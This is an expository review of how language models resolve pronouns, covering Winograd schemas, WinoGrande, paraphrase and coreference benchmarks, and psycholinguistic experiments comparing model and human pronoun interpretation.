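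Progress was slow at first. The only formal competition took place in 2016, with six programs and 60 pronoun problems drawn mostly from published writing. The best program got 58%. In 2018 Trinh and Le used a simpler method than the hand-built reasoning systems of the time. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used a neural language model to calculate which version was more probable. Their method got 63.7% on the 273 sentences. The next year OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7%, and Kocijan and others reached 72.5% with BERT after giving it extra training on pronoun problems. By November 2019 the record was 90.1%. GPT-3 got 88.3% in 2020 without special training on schemas, although its training text included some of the test questions.

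People don't score 100% either. David Bender measured 92.1% in 2015 on about half the set, and a later group of online workers scored 96.5% on all of it. A third study gives 86.5% in a footnote without explaining how it was measured. A model at 90% was therefore already within the range of human scores.

The model that scored 90.1% had first been trained on a much larger collection, *WINOGRANDE*. To build it, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write about 38,000 pairs of sentences with a blank in place of the pronoun. Three other workers checked each sentence. The researchers kept it if most of the three chose the right answer, they agreed that it was clear, and the words around the blank didn't give it away. This left about 53,000 sentences.

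They then looked for statistical clues that people can't see. They used 6,000 sentences to tune the model RoBERTa, then used it to turn the other 47,000 into vectors. Next they trained 64 very simple classifiers to predict the answers from the vectors, each on a random 10,000 sentences, and tested each classifier on the rest. If at least three quarters of the classifiers tested on a sentence got it right, the sentence probably contained such a clue. The researchers deleted up to 500 of these sentences at a time, starting with those the classifiers most often got right, and repeated the process until few were left to delete.

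WinoGrande's filter removed a pair of sentences in which William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak in one version and very strong in the other. A model can solve this pair by matching the unflattering word with the unflattering description. The filter kept a pair in which Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less time, or more, to get ready for school. WinoGrande split the remaining 12,282 sentences into training and test portions. People got 94.0% of the test sentences right, and RoBERTa got 79.1% after training on all the available training sentences, including those the filter had removed. When RoBERTa received only the words near the blank, it got 50.0%, which is chance level with two choices, so the filter had worked against that kind of clue.

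The human figure slightly overstates how well individuals do, because it is the majority vote of three workers, and majorities make fewer mistakes than individuals. If each worker were right 85% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. In practice people tend to get the same bad items wrong, so voting helps less, and individuals probably did better than 85%. The earlier check also raised the figure by removing sentences that most people got wrong.

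By 2021 a larger model with more training had reached 91.3% on WinoGrande, and in 2022 Kocijan and colleagues declared the original challenge defeated, though they did not think anyone had solved common sense. They say they were wrong to assume that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine would have to do the same. This is a sound point about the test, but their evidence that models lacked common sense comes from systems built up to 2022 and provides little evidence about later ones.

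Scores for the newest models are hard to find because developers now report other benchmarks. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, compiled 52 benchmarks from official publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and WinoGrande isn't among them. They found that developers tend to drop a benchmark once their models score highly on it. GPT-4 had already reached 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, and models have improved a great deal since, so the leading systems of 2026 very likely get nearly all the sound items right.

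Some of the items are flawed, however. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, translated the 1,767 WinoGrande test sentences by hand and found that 89 of them (5%) were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. A perfect reader who had to guess on those 89 would average about 97.5%, so small differences between top-scoring models mean very little.

### Scoring sentences and scoring pairs

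The usual score counts each sentence separately, so it ignores the most useful feature of a schema, which is that its sentences come in pairs. Yamakoshi and colleagues reported two scores that use the pairing. The strict score requires right answers on both sentences, while the weak score requires only a shift in the right direction from one sentence to the other.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the trophy schema (the figures are invented):

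| Last word | Trophy | Suitcase | Model's choice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | 0.80 | 0.20 | trophy | trophy |
| small | 0.60 | 0.40 | trophy | suitcase |

Changing "large" to "small" doubles the probability the model assigns to the suitcase, so the model passes under the weak score. The trophy still has the higher probability, so the model fails under the strict score. The usual method would give it one out of two.

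The reason is clearer on a logarithmic scale. The base-2 logarithm of the trophy's probability divided by the suitcase's is log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 2 for "large" and log₂(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.58 for "small". A positive number means that the model considers the trophy more likely. The average of the two, 1.29, is the model's standing preference for the trophy, regardless of the last word. Half the difference between them, 0.71, is the effect of that word, which raises the preference for "large" and lowers it for "small". The model passes the weak test if the word has any effect in the right direction, as it does here. To pass the strict test, the effect must be larger than the standing preference, so the model fails.

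Guessing would earn 50% on single sentences and 25% on the strict score. On the weak score, random shifts would be in the right direction half the time. Passing a pair on the strict score also means passing it on the weak one.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, argued for strict scoring and applied it to a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande. On the original schemas, the model got 89.7% of the sentences right (28 wrong out of 272) but only 79.4% of the pairs (28 failed out of 136). Each failed pair therefore contained exactly one mistake, which means the model chose the same candidate in both sentences even though the correct answer changed.

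The model's 79.4% is a score for pairs, so comparing it with a human score for single sentences would be unfair. People who get 92.1% of sentences right could score as low as 84.2% on pairs, if every mistake falls in a different pair. In that case, the model would trail them by 4.8 percentage points rather than 12.7.

Strict scoring can also hide some of what a model has learned. To test how much models had learned before any training on schemas, Elazar and colleagues replaced the pronoun with the correct antecedent and had each model choose the missing word, such as "large" or "small" after "because the trophy is too". On WinoGrande, the best model, the largest version of ALBERT, got 58.7% of single items right, above the 50% expected from guessing, but only 20.8% of pairs. Because guessing would get 25% of pairs, the researchers described the performance as random.

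ALBERT's results don't look random when counted by pair. Of the 144 pairs, it got both sentences right in 30 and both wrong in only 5, and it chose the same word twice in the other 109. Random guessing would produce about as many pairs entirely wrong as entirely right. ALBERT changed its answer in only about a quarter of the pairs, but when it did, it was right six times out of seven. It had strong preferences for particular words and some sensitivity to the situation, and the strict score mainly reflected the preferences.

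### Word associations and nonsense sentences

The original schemas also contain the kind of clue that Levesque wanted to exclude. Trichelair and colleagues asked people to look for items in which one candidate goes better with the words around the pronoun, and those people found 37 among the 273, or about 13.5%. In one item, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The roof goes better with "repaired" because people seldom talk about repairing trees.

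Items that can be solved by obvious associations can't account for much of the models' success. When Elazar and colleagues left them out, RoBERTa's score on single sentences fell only from 89.7% to 89.5%, and its score on pairs from 79.4% to 79.1%. If the model had relied mainly on such associations, its scores would have fallen much more.

People may not notice every association, so the researchers also tested the model on sentences with essential parts removed. In one control they deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and the model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. In the other they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". Doing better than chance on either control should require some clue unrelated to the situation. The table gives the percentage of single sentences answered correctly, followed by the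 percentage of pairs.

| Test set | Whole sentence | Candidates deleted | Only the part with the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schemas | 89.7 / 79.4 | 60.7 / 40.4 | 64.9 / 33.9 |
| Original schemas without the association items | 89.5 / 79.1 | 58.1 / 34.4 | 59.9 / 25.0 |
| WinoGrande | 71.5 / 58.5 | 53.1 / 31.1 | 53.1 / 22.3 |
| Guessing | 50 / 25 | 50 / 25 | 50 / 25 |

With the candidates deleted, the model solved 40% of the original pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. WinoGrande has fewer giveaways, which suggests that the filter worked reasonably well. Some of the clues may come from memorized text. RoBERTa solved both nonsense versions of the trophy schema, which is the most famous one and is quoted on many web pages.

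The controls show that part of the original score isn't evidence of understanding, because the model can get it without the whole sentence. With the whole sentence, the score rises from 40% to 79% of pairs. This gain depends on how the parts of the sentence fit together. The model could be representing the situation, or it could be matching a longer pattern such as "doesn't fit in … too large", and deleting words can't distinguish the two.

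### Paraphrased schemas

A better way to tell them apart is to reword the sentence, as in the example of George's missed call. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote sentences from WinoGrande's validation set, whose answers are public, so that the blank came at the end. The Robert and Samuel sentence might become "Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so the one with less time to get ready was ___". Five language models drafted the paraphrases, and the researchers chose among them and corrected many by hand. They dropped 82 of the original 1,267 items as faulty.

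Every model tested did worse on the new versions. Meta's largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, Google's mid-sized Gemma 2 from 74% to 68%, and the largest of Meta's older OPT models from 69% to 58%. Guessing would score 50%, so OPT lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The models may have memorised the original items, a possibility that Gevers and colleagues checked in several ways. They searched the public training text of Pythia, a family of open models, and found none of the validation items, yet the largest Pythia model's score fell from 63% to 52%. They found 22 of the items in the training text of the first LLaMA models, which did not do significantly better on those than on the rest. With only 22 items, though, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

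They also paraphrased 100 of the original Winograd schemas, many of which appear in training data, and 100 items from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers have never been public. The largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 88% to 66% on the Winograd schemas and from 79% to 70% on the WinoGrande items. Memorization therefore probably inflates scores on the original challenge, but it doesn't explain the drop on WinoGrande.

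A change in the scoring might explain the drop in performance on the paraphrases. For the original sentences, the researchers put each name in the blank and compared how probable the model found the words that followed. Nothing follows the blank in the paraphrases, so they compared the probabilities of the names themselves. That comparison is affected by any general preference the model has for "Robert" over "Samuel", perhaps because it is the more common name or came earlier in the sentence. In the trophy example, such a preference was enough to turn a weak pass into a strict failure. Gevers and colleagues consider the new method a better measure of whether a model can link the name to the context, but they acknowledge that it could explain the drop. Until someone scores both versions in the same way, the result is only moderate evidence that the models depended on the original wording.

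Rewording can change people's answers too, as the passive version of the council sentence shows. This is less of a worry with WinoGrande, which has a blank for a name instead of a pronoun, so writers' habits about when to use pronouns don't affect the answers. The blank also makes WinoGrande an incomplete test of pronoun interpretation. It tests whether a model knows who is likely to have less time, but a reader needs more than that to interpret "he".

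### Ordinary pronouns

Schema writers assumed that a program that could solve their puzzles would easily resolve the pronouns in newspapers and novels. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada and Cheung, 2024) tested whether systems that do better on schemas also do better on ordinary text. It compared two transformers, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is a general language model, and Maverick, a specialist system. Llama received 32 worked examples and then a question about each pronoun. Maverick had been trained on OntoNotes, a large collection of news, conversations and web pages in which experts have marked coreference.

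Each item offered two candidates, the true antecedent and one other expression from the same passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset | Source of the sentences | Maverick | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | news, conversations, web | 96 | 87 |
| OntoGUM | many genres, including forums and video blogs | 90 | 84 |
| PreCo | English exams | 94 | 88 |
| ARRAU | news and conversations | 90 | 87 |
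| GAP | Wikipedia | 88 | 77 |
| KnowRef | altered sentences from internet forums | 87 | 73 |
| DPR | schemas by undergraduates | 78 | 82 |
| SuperGLUE version of the challenge | schemas and similar problems | 73 | 77 |
| Original schemas | schemas by experts | 71 | 82 |
| WinoGrande, items about people | schemas by online workers | 60 | 80 |

Llama did better than Maverick on all four sets of true schemas, but Maverick did better on everything that started out as ordinary text. The ability to solve schemas and the ability to resolve ordinary pronouns do go together to some extent, since a smaller Llama generally did better than an old rule-based program on both kinds of text.

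Maverick's 96% on OntoNotes should count for less because the model was trained on text from the same collection. A version trained on PreCo instead scored only 71% on OntoNotes, well below Llama. But the version trained on OntoNotes also beat Llama on PreCo, ARRAU and GAP, and these results are better evidence of its ability because it had no such advantage there.

Llama can resolve Winograd schemas like the one about the trophy and the suitcase but still get easier pronouns wrong. Porada and Cheung first suspected that the model was neglecting gender and number, which never help with a schema but often settle an ordinary case. To test this, they added statements such as "The grammatical gender of 'Jim' is male" to the question. Accuracy on ARRAU rose from 86% to 87% when they stated gender and did not rise when they stated number, so neglecting these cues was not the main cause of the errors.

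They also suggest that schemas suit language models because the right antecedent is the one that makes the more probable sentence when it replaces the pronoun, and these models are trained to judge how probable sentences are. In ordinary text, the noun that makes the most probable sentence may not be the one the writer meant. Maverick, the specialist system, seems to be better at following a person or thing that a passage mentions repeatedly. When the researchers used Maverick's answer for such cases and Llama's for the rest, the combination beat both systems on most of the datasets, scoring 84% on the original schemas and 95% on PreCo.

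One can reply that the datasets don't all measure the same thing, because annotators have to decide what counts as coreference and different projects have decided differently. For example, if a text mentions "parents" in general and later "they", one set of guidelines may link the two and another may not. Guidelines may also differ on pronouns without a named antecedent, such as "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home". A specialist model learns its annotators' conventions, while a general model that has seen 32 examples may give a sensible answer that doesn't match the answer key.

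The two-candidate format removes some of these disputes, since neither system has to decide whether a pronoun has an antecedent or where the antecedent begins and ends. Maverick's lead on ARRAU, whose guidelines differ from those of OntoNotes, also suggests that convention doesn't explain the whole gap. But the choice of training collection matters a great deal, since a system with the same design loses 25 points when trained on a different one. It is fair to conclude that Llama 3.1 had a real weakness with some ordinary pronouns, though how serious it was is uncertain. The model dates from 2024, and later models may not share the weakness.

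Porada's doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2025), turned this difficulty into a general criticism of the field. He borrowed two ideas from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly. A concept is contested if researchers disagree about how to define it, as they do with coreference. Tests of an ability have convergent validity if they give similar results, but coreference tests often rank the same systems in different orders. A high score may therefore reflect the peculiarities of one dataset rather than an ability that carries over to others. Porada also found that much of the progress reported over five years disappeared when he gave competing coreference systems the same underlying language model.

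His remedy was to test a narrower ability that interpretation often depends on, telling plausible events from implausible ones. Reading "he" as Robert in the wake-up sentence means judging it more plausible that Robert had less time. That judgment shouldn't change if "my friend" replaces "Robert". In experiments with models such as RoBERTa, first published in 2021, Porada found that small changes like this did affect the models' judgments. A model could rate it highly plausible that a person breathes, but not that a dentist breathes.

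## Psycholinguistic experiments repeated on language models

Psychologists design test sentences that change one thing at a time, such as the verb or the distance between the pronoun and its antecedent, and they have already recorded how people respond. Researchers can give the same sentences to a language model and check whether each change has the same effect. Many of these sentences have no right answer, so researchers compare the model's output with people's preferences.

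Researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to "he" and "she", measure its surprisal, or ask it a question. They can also have it write a continuation and record whom it mentions, as they would with a human participant.

A match between a language model's pronoun choices and people's shows that a system with no built-in rules about pronouns can learn the human pattern from text. The model may still not reach its answers the way people do, since either knowledge of events or patterns in wording could produce the match. A mismatch is hard to interpret too, because the model may lack the knowledge or the test may fail to reveal it.

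Surprisal predicts reading times well on average, but less well for sentences that mislead the reader. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) discusses sentences that begin "The girl fed the lamb", which readers first take to mean that the girl did the feeding. When the next words show that someone fed lamb to the girl, people take over 300 milliseconds longer to read those words than in an unambiguous version. Differences in surprisal could not account for this delay in any of the models tested. A model's surprisal may therefore rise where people slow down without showing how much difficulty they have.

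### Early results on implicit causality

Most of this work uses implicit causality, because psychologists have already published human scores for hundreds of verbs. The early results were mixed. Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs*, describe a 2020 study by Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler in which the biases of a large GPT-2 were weaker than people's and sometimes opposite. Also in 2020, Davis and van Schijndel found that the largest GPT-2 gave lower surprisal to the pronoun that matched the verb's bias. But the verb only weakly affected the model's internal representation of the pronoun, and they concluded that the behaviour was mostly superficial.

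*John praised Mary because he?* compared six models with people on all 305 verbs for which Ferstl and colleagues had published scores. The researchers made 200 versions of each sentence with different names. The two left-to-right models, GPT and GPT-2, predicted the word after "because". The other four read a whole sentence ending in a made-up noun, such as "was a dax". BERT and RoBERTa filled in a blank. The two ELECTRA models, which are trained to spot words that don't belong in a text, judged complete sentences with "he" or "she".

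BERT and the medium-sized GPT-2 gave the object's pronoun the higher probability after almost every verb, whereas people chose the subject after about half the verbs and the object after the rest. The researchers corrected for this bias by subtracting each pronoun's average probability across verbs. Suppose a model gives "he" 0.30 and "she" 0.70 after "John apologised to Mary because", and 0.10 and 0.90 after "John praised Mary because". "She" is more probable both times. Subtracting the averages, 0.20 for "he" and 0.80 for "she", leaves "he" higher after "apologised" and "she" higher after "praised", which matches people's choices.

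The table gives the rank correlation between each model's scores and people's. A correlation of 1 means that both put the verbs in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Model | Words it can use | Correlation | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | earlier words | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2, medium | earlier words | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| BERT | both sides | 0.58 | 0.65 |
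| RoBERTa, large | both sides | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| ELECTRA | both sides | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| ELECTRA, large | both sides | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The left-to-right models did much worse, though they also had a different task. Part of the gap came from how they used what they had learned. When the researchers predicted people's scores from GPT's internal vectors for the verbs, the correlation was as high as 0.67. GPT had learned a good deal about which person each verb favours, but this knowledge had little effect on which pronoun it predicted.

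In a second experiment, each sentence gave a reason that either fitted the verb's bias or went against it. All six models chose the right pronoun more often than chance. The four that read the words on both sides of the pronoun made more mistakes when the reason went against the bias, and the smaller ELECTRA, which had one of the highest correlations with people, was affected most. GPT and GPT-2 showed no clear pattern. The researchers concluded that the models give too much weight to the verb and too little to the meaning of the whole sentence. The verb's bias also affects people, but it mainly slows them down, and they usually still identify the right person. These models process each sentence in a single pass and can't spend longer on a harder one, so some of their errors may correspond to people's delays.

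The preference for objects also appeared in other languages. Kankowski and colleagues describe a 2022 study of German versions of GPT-2 and BERT in which changing the names or genders affected the models' choices more than changing the type of verb. In English, the object is usually also the most recently mentioned person, so a preference for objects is hard to distinguish from a preference for the nearest name. Either preference differs from the human tendency to favour subjects.

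Davis and van Schijndel (2021), in *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning*, tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa in four languages. In "the man admired the woman because ___ was there", English BERT gave "she" a score of 0.97 and "he" 0.01. The English and Chinese models showed the verb's expected effect on the pronoun, mostly on top of a general preference for the object. The Spanish and Italian models showed little or no effect, although people show much the same effect across languages.

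The likely reason is that Spanish and Italian speakers usually leave out subject pronouns. In the text collections that Davis and van Schijndel checked, pronouns made up only 2% of subjects in Spanish and 3% in Italian, so these models give "he" and "she" a low probability in the blank, whatever the verb. To test this, the researchers inserted the missing pronouns into about 4,000 sentences in each language and briefly trained the models on them. Two of the three Italian models then favoured the object more after verbs like "admire", and one of the two Spanish models began to favour the subject after verbs like "frighten". The other Spanish model still showed no effect.

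The extra training is unlikely to have taught the models whom each verb favours. The sentences contained none of the test verbs, the inserted pronouns alternated between masculine and feminine, and training on the same sentences without the inserted pronouns had no such effect. Conversely, training the English models on 4,000 English sentences with pronouns deleted greatly weakened the effect of the verb. A model can therefore fail a test like this even if it has learned what the test is meant to measure.

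Chat systems gave much clearer results. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, had ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model, complete sentences such as "Gary feared Anna because", running each one 1,000 times. After verbs like "fear", 95% of ChatGPT's completions and 89% of Vicuna's used a pronoun for the object, compared with 0% and 1% after verbs like "scare". The results hardly changed when the researchers left out sentences printed in the psychology papers, which the models might have seen in training.

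Vicuna's nearly absolute preference about whom to mention after "feared" is stronger than the preference people show. It also didn't require much general ability to connect events. In another of the 12 experiments, a woman called Sharon steps on a piece of glass while swimming, and the models had to say whether she cut her foot. ChatGPT said yes 51% of the time if she then called desperately for help, and 26% if the story instead said she had been looking for her watch. Vicuna's figures were 25% and 20%, which is no reliable difference, so it gave no sign of linking the glass to the cry for help.

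### "Because" and "and so"

A test that uses only "because" can't show whether a model combines the verb with the kind of event that comes next. People mostly write about Mary after "Mary fascinated Peter because" and about Peter after "Mary fascinated Peter and so", but "admired" reverses this pattern. In a German experiment by Solstad and Bott, 52 people wrote 2,080 such continuations. The more often they mentioned a verb's subject after "because", the less often they mentioned it after "and so", with a correlation of −0.94.

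Kankowski and colleagues gave the same task to ten German and multilingual models, none tuned for chat and each small enough to run on one high-end consumer graphics card. They collected 6,080 full continuations per model rather than just comparing pronoun probabilities, because German speakers can put other words between "because" and the subject, and a model may use a name instead of a pronoun. Nine of the ten models distinguished the two types of verb after "and so". Only the largest purely German model, a 6.4-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, also did so after "because", and its correlation was −0.48.

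*Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models* (2025), a follow-up by Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, examined why chat systems had done so much better. It compared four models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The table gives the correlation between preferences after "because" and preferences after "and so", for people and for models.

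| | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Llama, 8 billion | −0.08 | −0.74 |
| Mistral, 12 billion | −0.73 | −0.92 |
| People | −0.94 | |

Instruction tuning brought the two middle-sized Llamas much closer to people but did little for the smallest one. The researchers suggest that a large enough model learns the difference between the two types of verb in its main training, and that instruction tuning then strengthens this distinction. Conversations may contain more explicit explanations than ordinary text, and the people who rate a model's answers during tuning may favour answers that fit their own expectations. Nobody can check these explanations without the training data. Mistral differs from the Llamas in more than size, so its lead may have another cause.

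In some cases, the tuned Mistral showed a stronger preference than people did. After "admired … and so", it wrote about the subject 96.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people. This suggests that the model has learned the typical continuation well but is less sensitive to the many other things that can follow from admiring someone.

The researchers also ended the fragments with a comma instead of a connecting word, so that the model had to choose the connection itself. People gave an explanation 81% of the time. The models gave one 15 to 17% of the time before instruction tuning and, apart from the smallest Llama, 41 to 93% afterwards. In most models, the increase was limited to verbs like "admire". Only Mistral gave mostly explanations after both types of verb, and at 93% it again did so more often than people. None of the models continued with a result. Mistral's answers suggest that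 it associates these verbs with the idea of a cause as well as with the word "because", though a strong habit of explaining things, learned in tuning, would produce much the same answers.

### Production, interpretation and the Bayesian formula

According to the Bayesian formula, people should choose the subject more often when they interpret a pronoun than when they decide whom to mention next, because writers use pronouns more readily for subjects. Lam and colleagues looked for this difference in two Llama models (with 8 and 70 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, all instruction-tuned. They used 271 verbs, and the two names in each sentence were of the same gender. In one condition the text was "John infuriated Bill." and in the other it was "John infuriated Bill. He".

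Adding the pronoun made people choose the subject more often, by 16.8 percentage points after verbs like "infuriate" and 35.2 after verbs like "praise". The larger Llama's increases were close to these, at 20.8 and 31 points, when the researchers used a yes-or-no question. But the type of verb affected Llama's choices less than people's. Changing it shifted people's choices by 47.2 points without the pronoun and 28.8 with it, compared with 19.4 and 9.2 for Llama.

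The wording of the questions makes even the close match doubtful. The researchers asked only about the subject, so any general tendency to say yes counted as a preference for the subject. In the condition without a pronoun, they asked whether "the pronoun of the next sentence" would refer to John. This wording implies that the next sentence will contain a pronoun, which the condition was supposed to leave open. A model that was more likely to say yes about a pronoun in the text than about a hypothetical one would produce the same result without reasoning about why writers use pronouns.

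A full test would also estimate how often the model itself uses a pronoun for each person, and then check whether the formula predicts its interpretations better than the Expectancy and Mirror models do. German experiments by Kankowski and colleagues provide part of this evidence. They found that all ten models used simpler expressions, such as pronouns, more readily for subjects than for objects, and that the verb's bias made no difference to this choice. Kehler and Rohde proposed the same pattern for people. The experiments didn't test whether a model uses this pattern when it interprets somebody else's pronoun.

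### Why prompts and probabilities disagree

Lam and colleagues gave each model the same problem in four ways. The model chose between two names, continued the text, answered yes or no, or answered yes or no while the researchers recorded the probability of "yes". The answers often conflicted. With no pronoun in the text, the larger Llama nearly always picked the subject when it had to choose a name for the next sentence, but seldom began with that subject when it wrote the sentence itself. Either result alone would give a wrong picture of the model's preference.

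Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers turn probabilities into answers. Lam and colleagues always took the most probable word. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on each of ten items, this method records ten yeses, whereas ten people who were each 60% likely to say yes would give about six. The method makes a mild preference look absolute and hides a probability just below one half. The smaller Llama gave "yes" an average probability of 0.28 but seldom answered yes.

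A model that is asked a question about the sentence must also interpret the question, and it may favour "yes", or the name that comes first, for reasons unrelated to the pronoun. Instruction tuning changes how a model responds to questions and requests, and may narrow the range of continuations it typically writes. Lam and colleagues suggest that this narrowing explains why the results were least human-like when models continued the text, as the human participants had done.

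In 2023 Hu and Levy found that, for grammar and plausibility, reading a model's probabilities directly generally worked better than asking it for a judgment. Lam and colleagues got the most human-like results from plain yes-or-no answers in three of their four models. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the probability of "yes" is still an answer to a question. Hu and Levy's direct measure was the probability of the sentence itself, which can't show which of two men "he" refers to.

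Whether larger models look better can depend on how they are tested. *ExpliCa* (2025) tested seven models on sentences that connect events by cause or by time. Model size affected the models' answers to prompts differently from their scores based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The models also tended to confuse "after" with "because of", and the order in which a sentence mentioned the events strongly influenced their answers. If possible, researchers should use both prompts and perplexity scores, and give more weight to results on which the two agree.

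### Whether recent examples change the interpretation

People interpret pronouns partly based on what they have just heard. Johnson and Arnold (2022) had people listen to short stories about a man and a woman, so gender made clear who each pronoun referred to. For some listeners the pronoun always referred to the subject of the previous sentence, and for others it never did. When later stories had two characters of the same gender, making the pronouns ambiguous, listeners tended to follow the earlier pattern.

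Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation*, repeated the procedure with two models by keeping all the earlier stories, questions and answers in the prompt. FLAN-UL2, from Google, answered only 57% of the simple comprehension questions correctly and said yes to every question about an ambiguous pronoun, so its data were useless. InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, answered all the comprehension questions correctly and said yes to 68% of the ambiguous ones. The researchers asked about the subject half the time and about the other person half the time, so a habit of saying yes could not be mistaken for a preference for the subject.

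InstructGPT adjusted as people do with sentences like "Ada talked with Eva", where the verb favours neither person. It chose the subject as the pronoun's referent much less often after stories in which the pronoun never referred to the subject. When the stories used verbs of giving and receiving, the shift was in the same direction but weaker, and not statistically significant by the usual standard.

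The last experiment used a pattern based on meaning. In "Ada sent a letter to Eva", the goal, or the person who ends up with the letter, is Eva. In "Ada received a letter from Eva", it is Ada. Listeners who had repeatedly heard pronouns refer to the giver became more likely to choose the giver. InstructGPT, however, always answered yes when asked whether the pronoun referred to the goal, regardless of the preceding text.

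The model may have been unable to detect a pattern that depends on who gives and who receives. Its existing preference for the receiver was also so strong that a small shift towards the giver would not have shown up in its answers. The researchers acknowledge both explanations, but the experiment can't separate them. A fairer test would use verbs for which the model has no strong preference, or would measure changes in the probability of its answers.

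The 24 to 60 "participants" in each experiment were also runs of a single model with different amounts of randomness. In two of the three experiments, the runs varied significantly less than the people did. Significance tests on such data show that a result is stable for that model but can't show whether it holds for models in general.

### Distance, time and competing objects in longer stories

The experiments so far use one or two sentences. *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) uses longer stories that psychologists wrote to study situation models. In one, a mechanic kicks a metal chair, goes home for a tool and later feels foolish for having kicked "the metal furniture". Readers have to link this phrase to the chair, which was mentioned about 15 sentences earlier. They take longer to make the link if the trip lasted two hours than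 if it lasted ten minutes, even though the number of sentences is the same. This suggests that they track time in the story as well as their place in the text.

The researchers measured the surprisal of the later phrase in five open models: GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 12B, Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B. Each story had four versions, made by combining two factors. Version A should be easiest, version D hardest, and B and C in between. Because surprisal differed a lot from story to story, they rescaled it within each story so that the lowest of the four values became 0 and the highest 1. For example, surprisals of 5, 7, 6 and 9 bits for versions A to D would become 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. They then averaged the rescaled values over all the stories. They also asked each model a question about the antecedent and had another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, mark the answers.

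| Factors | Stories | Predicted order in surprisal | Predicted order in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the title drew attention to the antecedent; number of sentences in between | 16 | GPT-2 XL, Llama, Pythia, Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
| Distance in space and time within the story | 19 | Llama, Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
| How typical the antecedent was; how typical a competing object was | 19 | none | Llama |

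The title and the number of sentences, considered separately, each had an effect in the expected direction in all five models. These results are the clearest, but also the easiest to explain without a situation model. Words from the antecedent may make a related phrase more probable, and more so if they appeared recently or in the title.

Distance and time within the story are more interesting, because the researchers varied them while keeping the antecedent about 15 sentences away. A cue based on position in the text would miss the difference between ten minutes and two hours. But only two models had the right order, and the test is easy to pass by luck. If the four averages fell in random order, A would be lowest and D highest one time in 12. With five models, at least two would pass by chance about 6% of the time if their results were independent. The results aren't independent, because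 all five models read the same 19 stories and a quirk in the wording could push several of them the same way.

The third experiment varied whether the mechanic had kicked a chair or a stool, a less typical piece of furniture, and whether he then walked past a desk or a shelf. People have more trouble when the competing object is typical, because "furniture" brings it to mind too. None of the models' surprisals followed the predicted order. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people search their memory among competing candidates, and that nothing in a transformer is designed to do this. Surprisal may also be the wrong measure, because mentioning a desk could make the word "furniture" easier to predict even if it made the right piece of furniture harder to identify.

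The accuracy scores are inconclusive. In the first experiment, Llama and Mistral 24B answered nearly all the questions correctly, so their scores could differ only slightly between versions. In the third, Llama's scores followed the predicted order but were low overall.

All of these results rest on how the averages rank. The researchers ran no significance tests because there were so few stories. They also chose not to create extra "participants" by adding randomness, since there is no reason to think that such runs differ from one another as people do. That choice is sensible, but it leaves the findings tentative. The newest model tested dates from January 2025 and is well behind those of late 2026.

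The experiment also provides less evidence about pronouns than its subject suggests, because it used noun phrases such as "metal furniture". Such a phrase describes its antecedent and repeats a word from it, and both help a model predict the phrase. The pronoun "it" would do neither, so its surprisal would mostly show whether the model expected a pronoun at that point rather than which object the model had linked it to.

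## Whether people and models notice that a pronoun is ambiguous

A system can choose the usual antecedent of a pronoun without noticing that another was possible. In "Paul lent Rick the CD before he left for the holidays", either man might have been leaving. A reader who always picks the subject will say "Paul", and so will a reader who considers both men and leans slightly towards Paul. Winograd schemas always require a choice, so their results can't be used to distinguish these two readers. People don't always notice the ambiguity either.

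### Readers who leave a pronoun unresolved

In 2002 the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues proposed that readers often form an understanding of a text that is only "good enough" for the task at hand. Greene, McKoon and Ratcliff had reached a similar view of pronouns in 1992. They used test words to check whether a pronoun brought its antecedent to mind more than the other person in the text. They found no sign that it did, and proposed that readers don't resolve pronouns automatically. Other psychologists later suggested that readers do link the pronoun to its antecedent, but push the other person out of mind only when the task demands it. Otherwise, the test words would show no difference between the two people.

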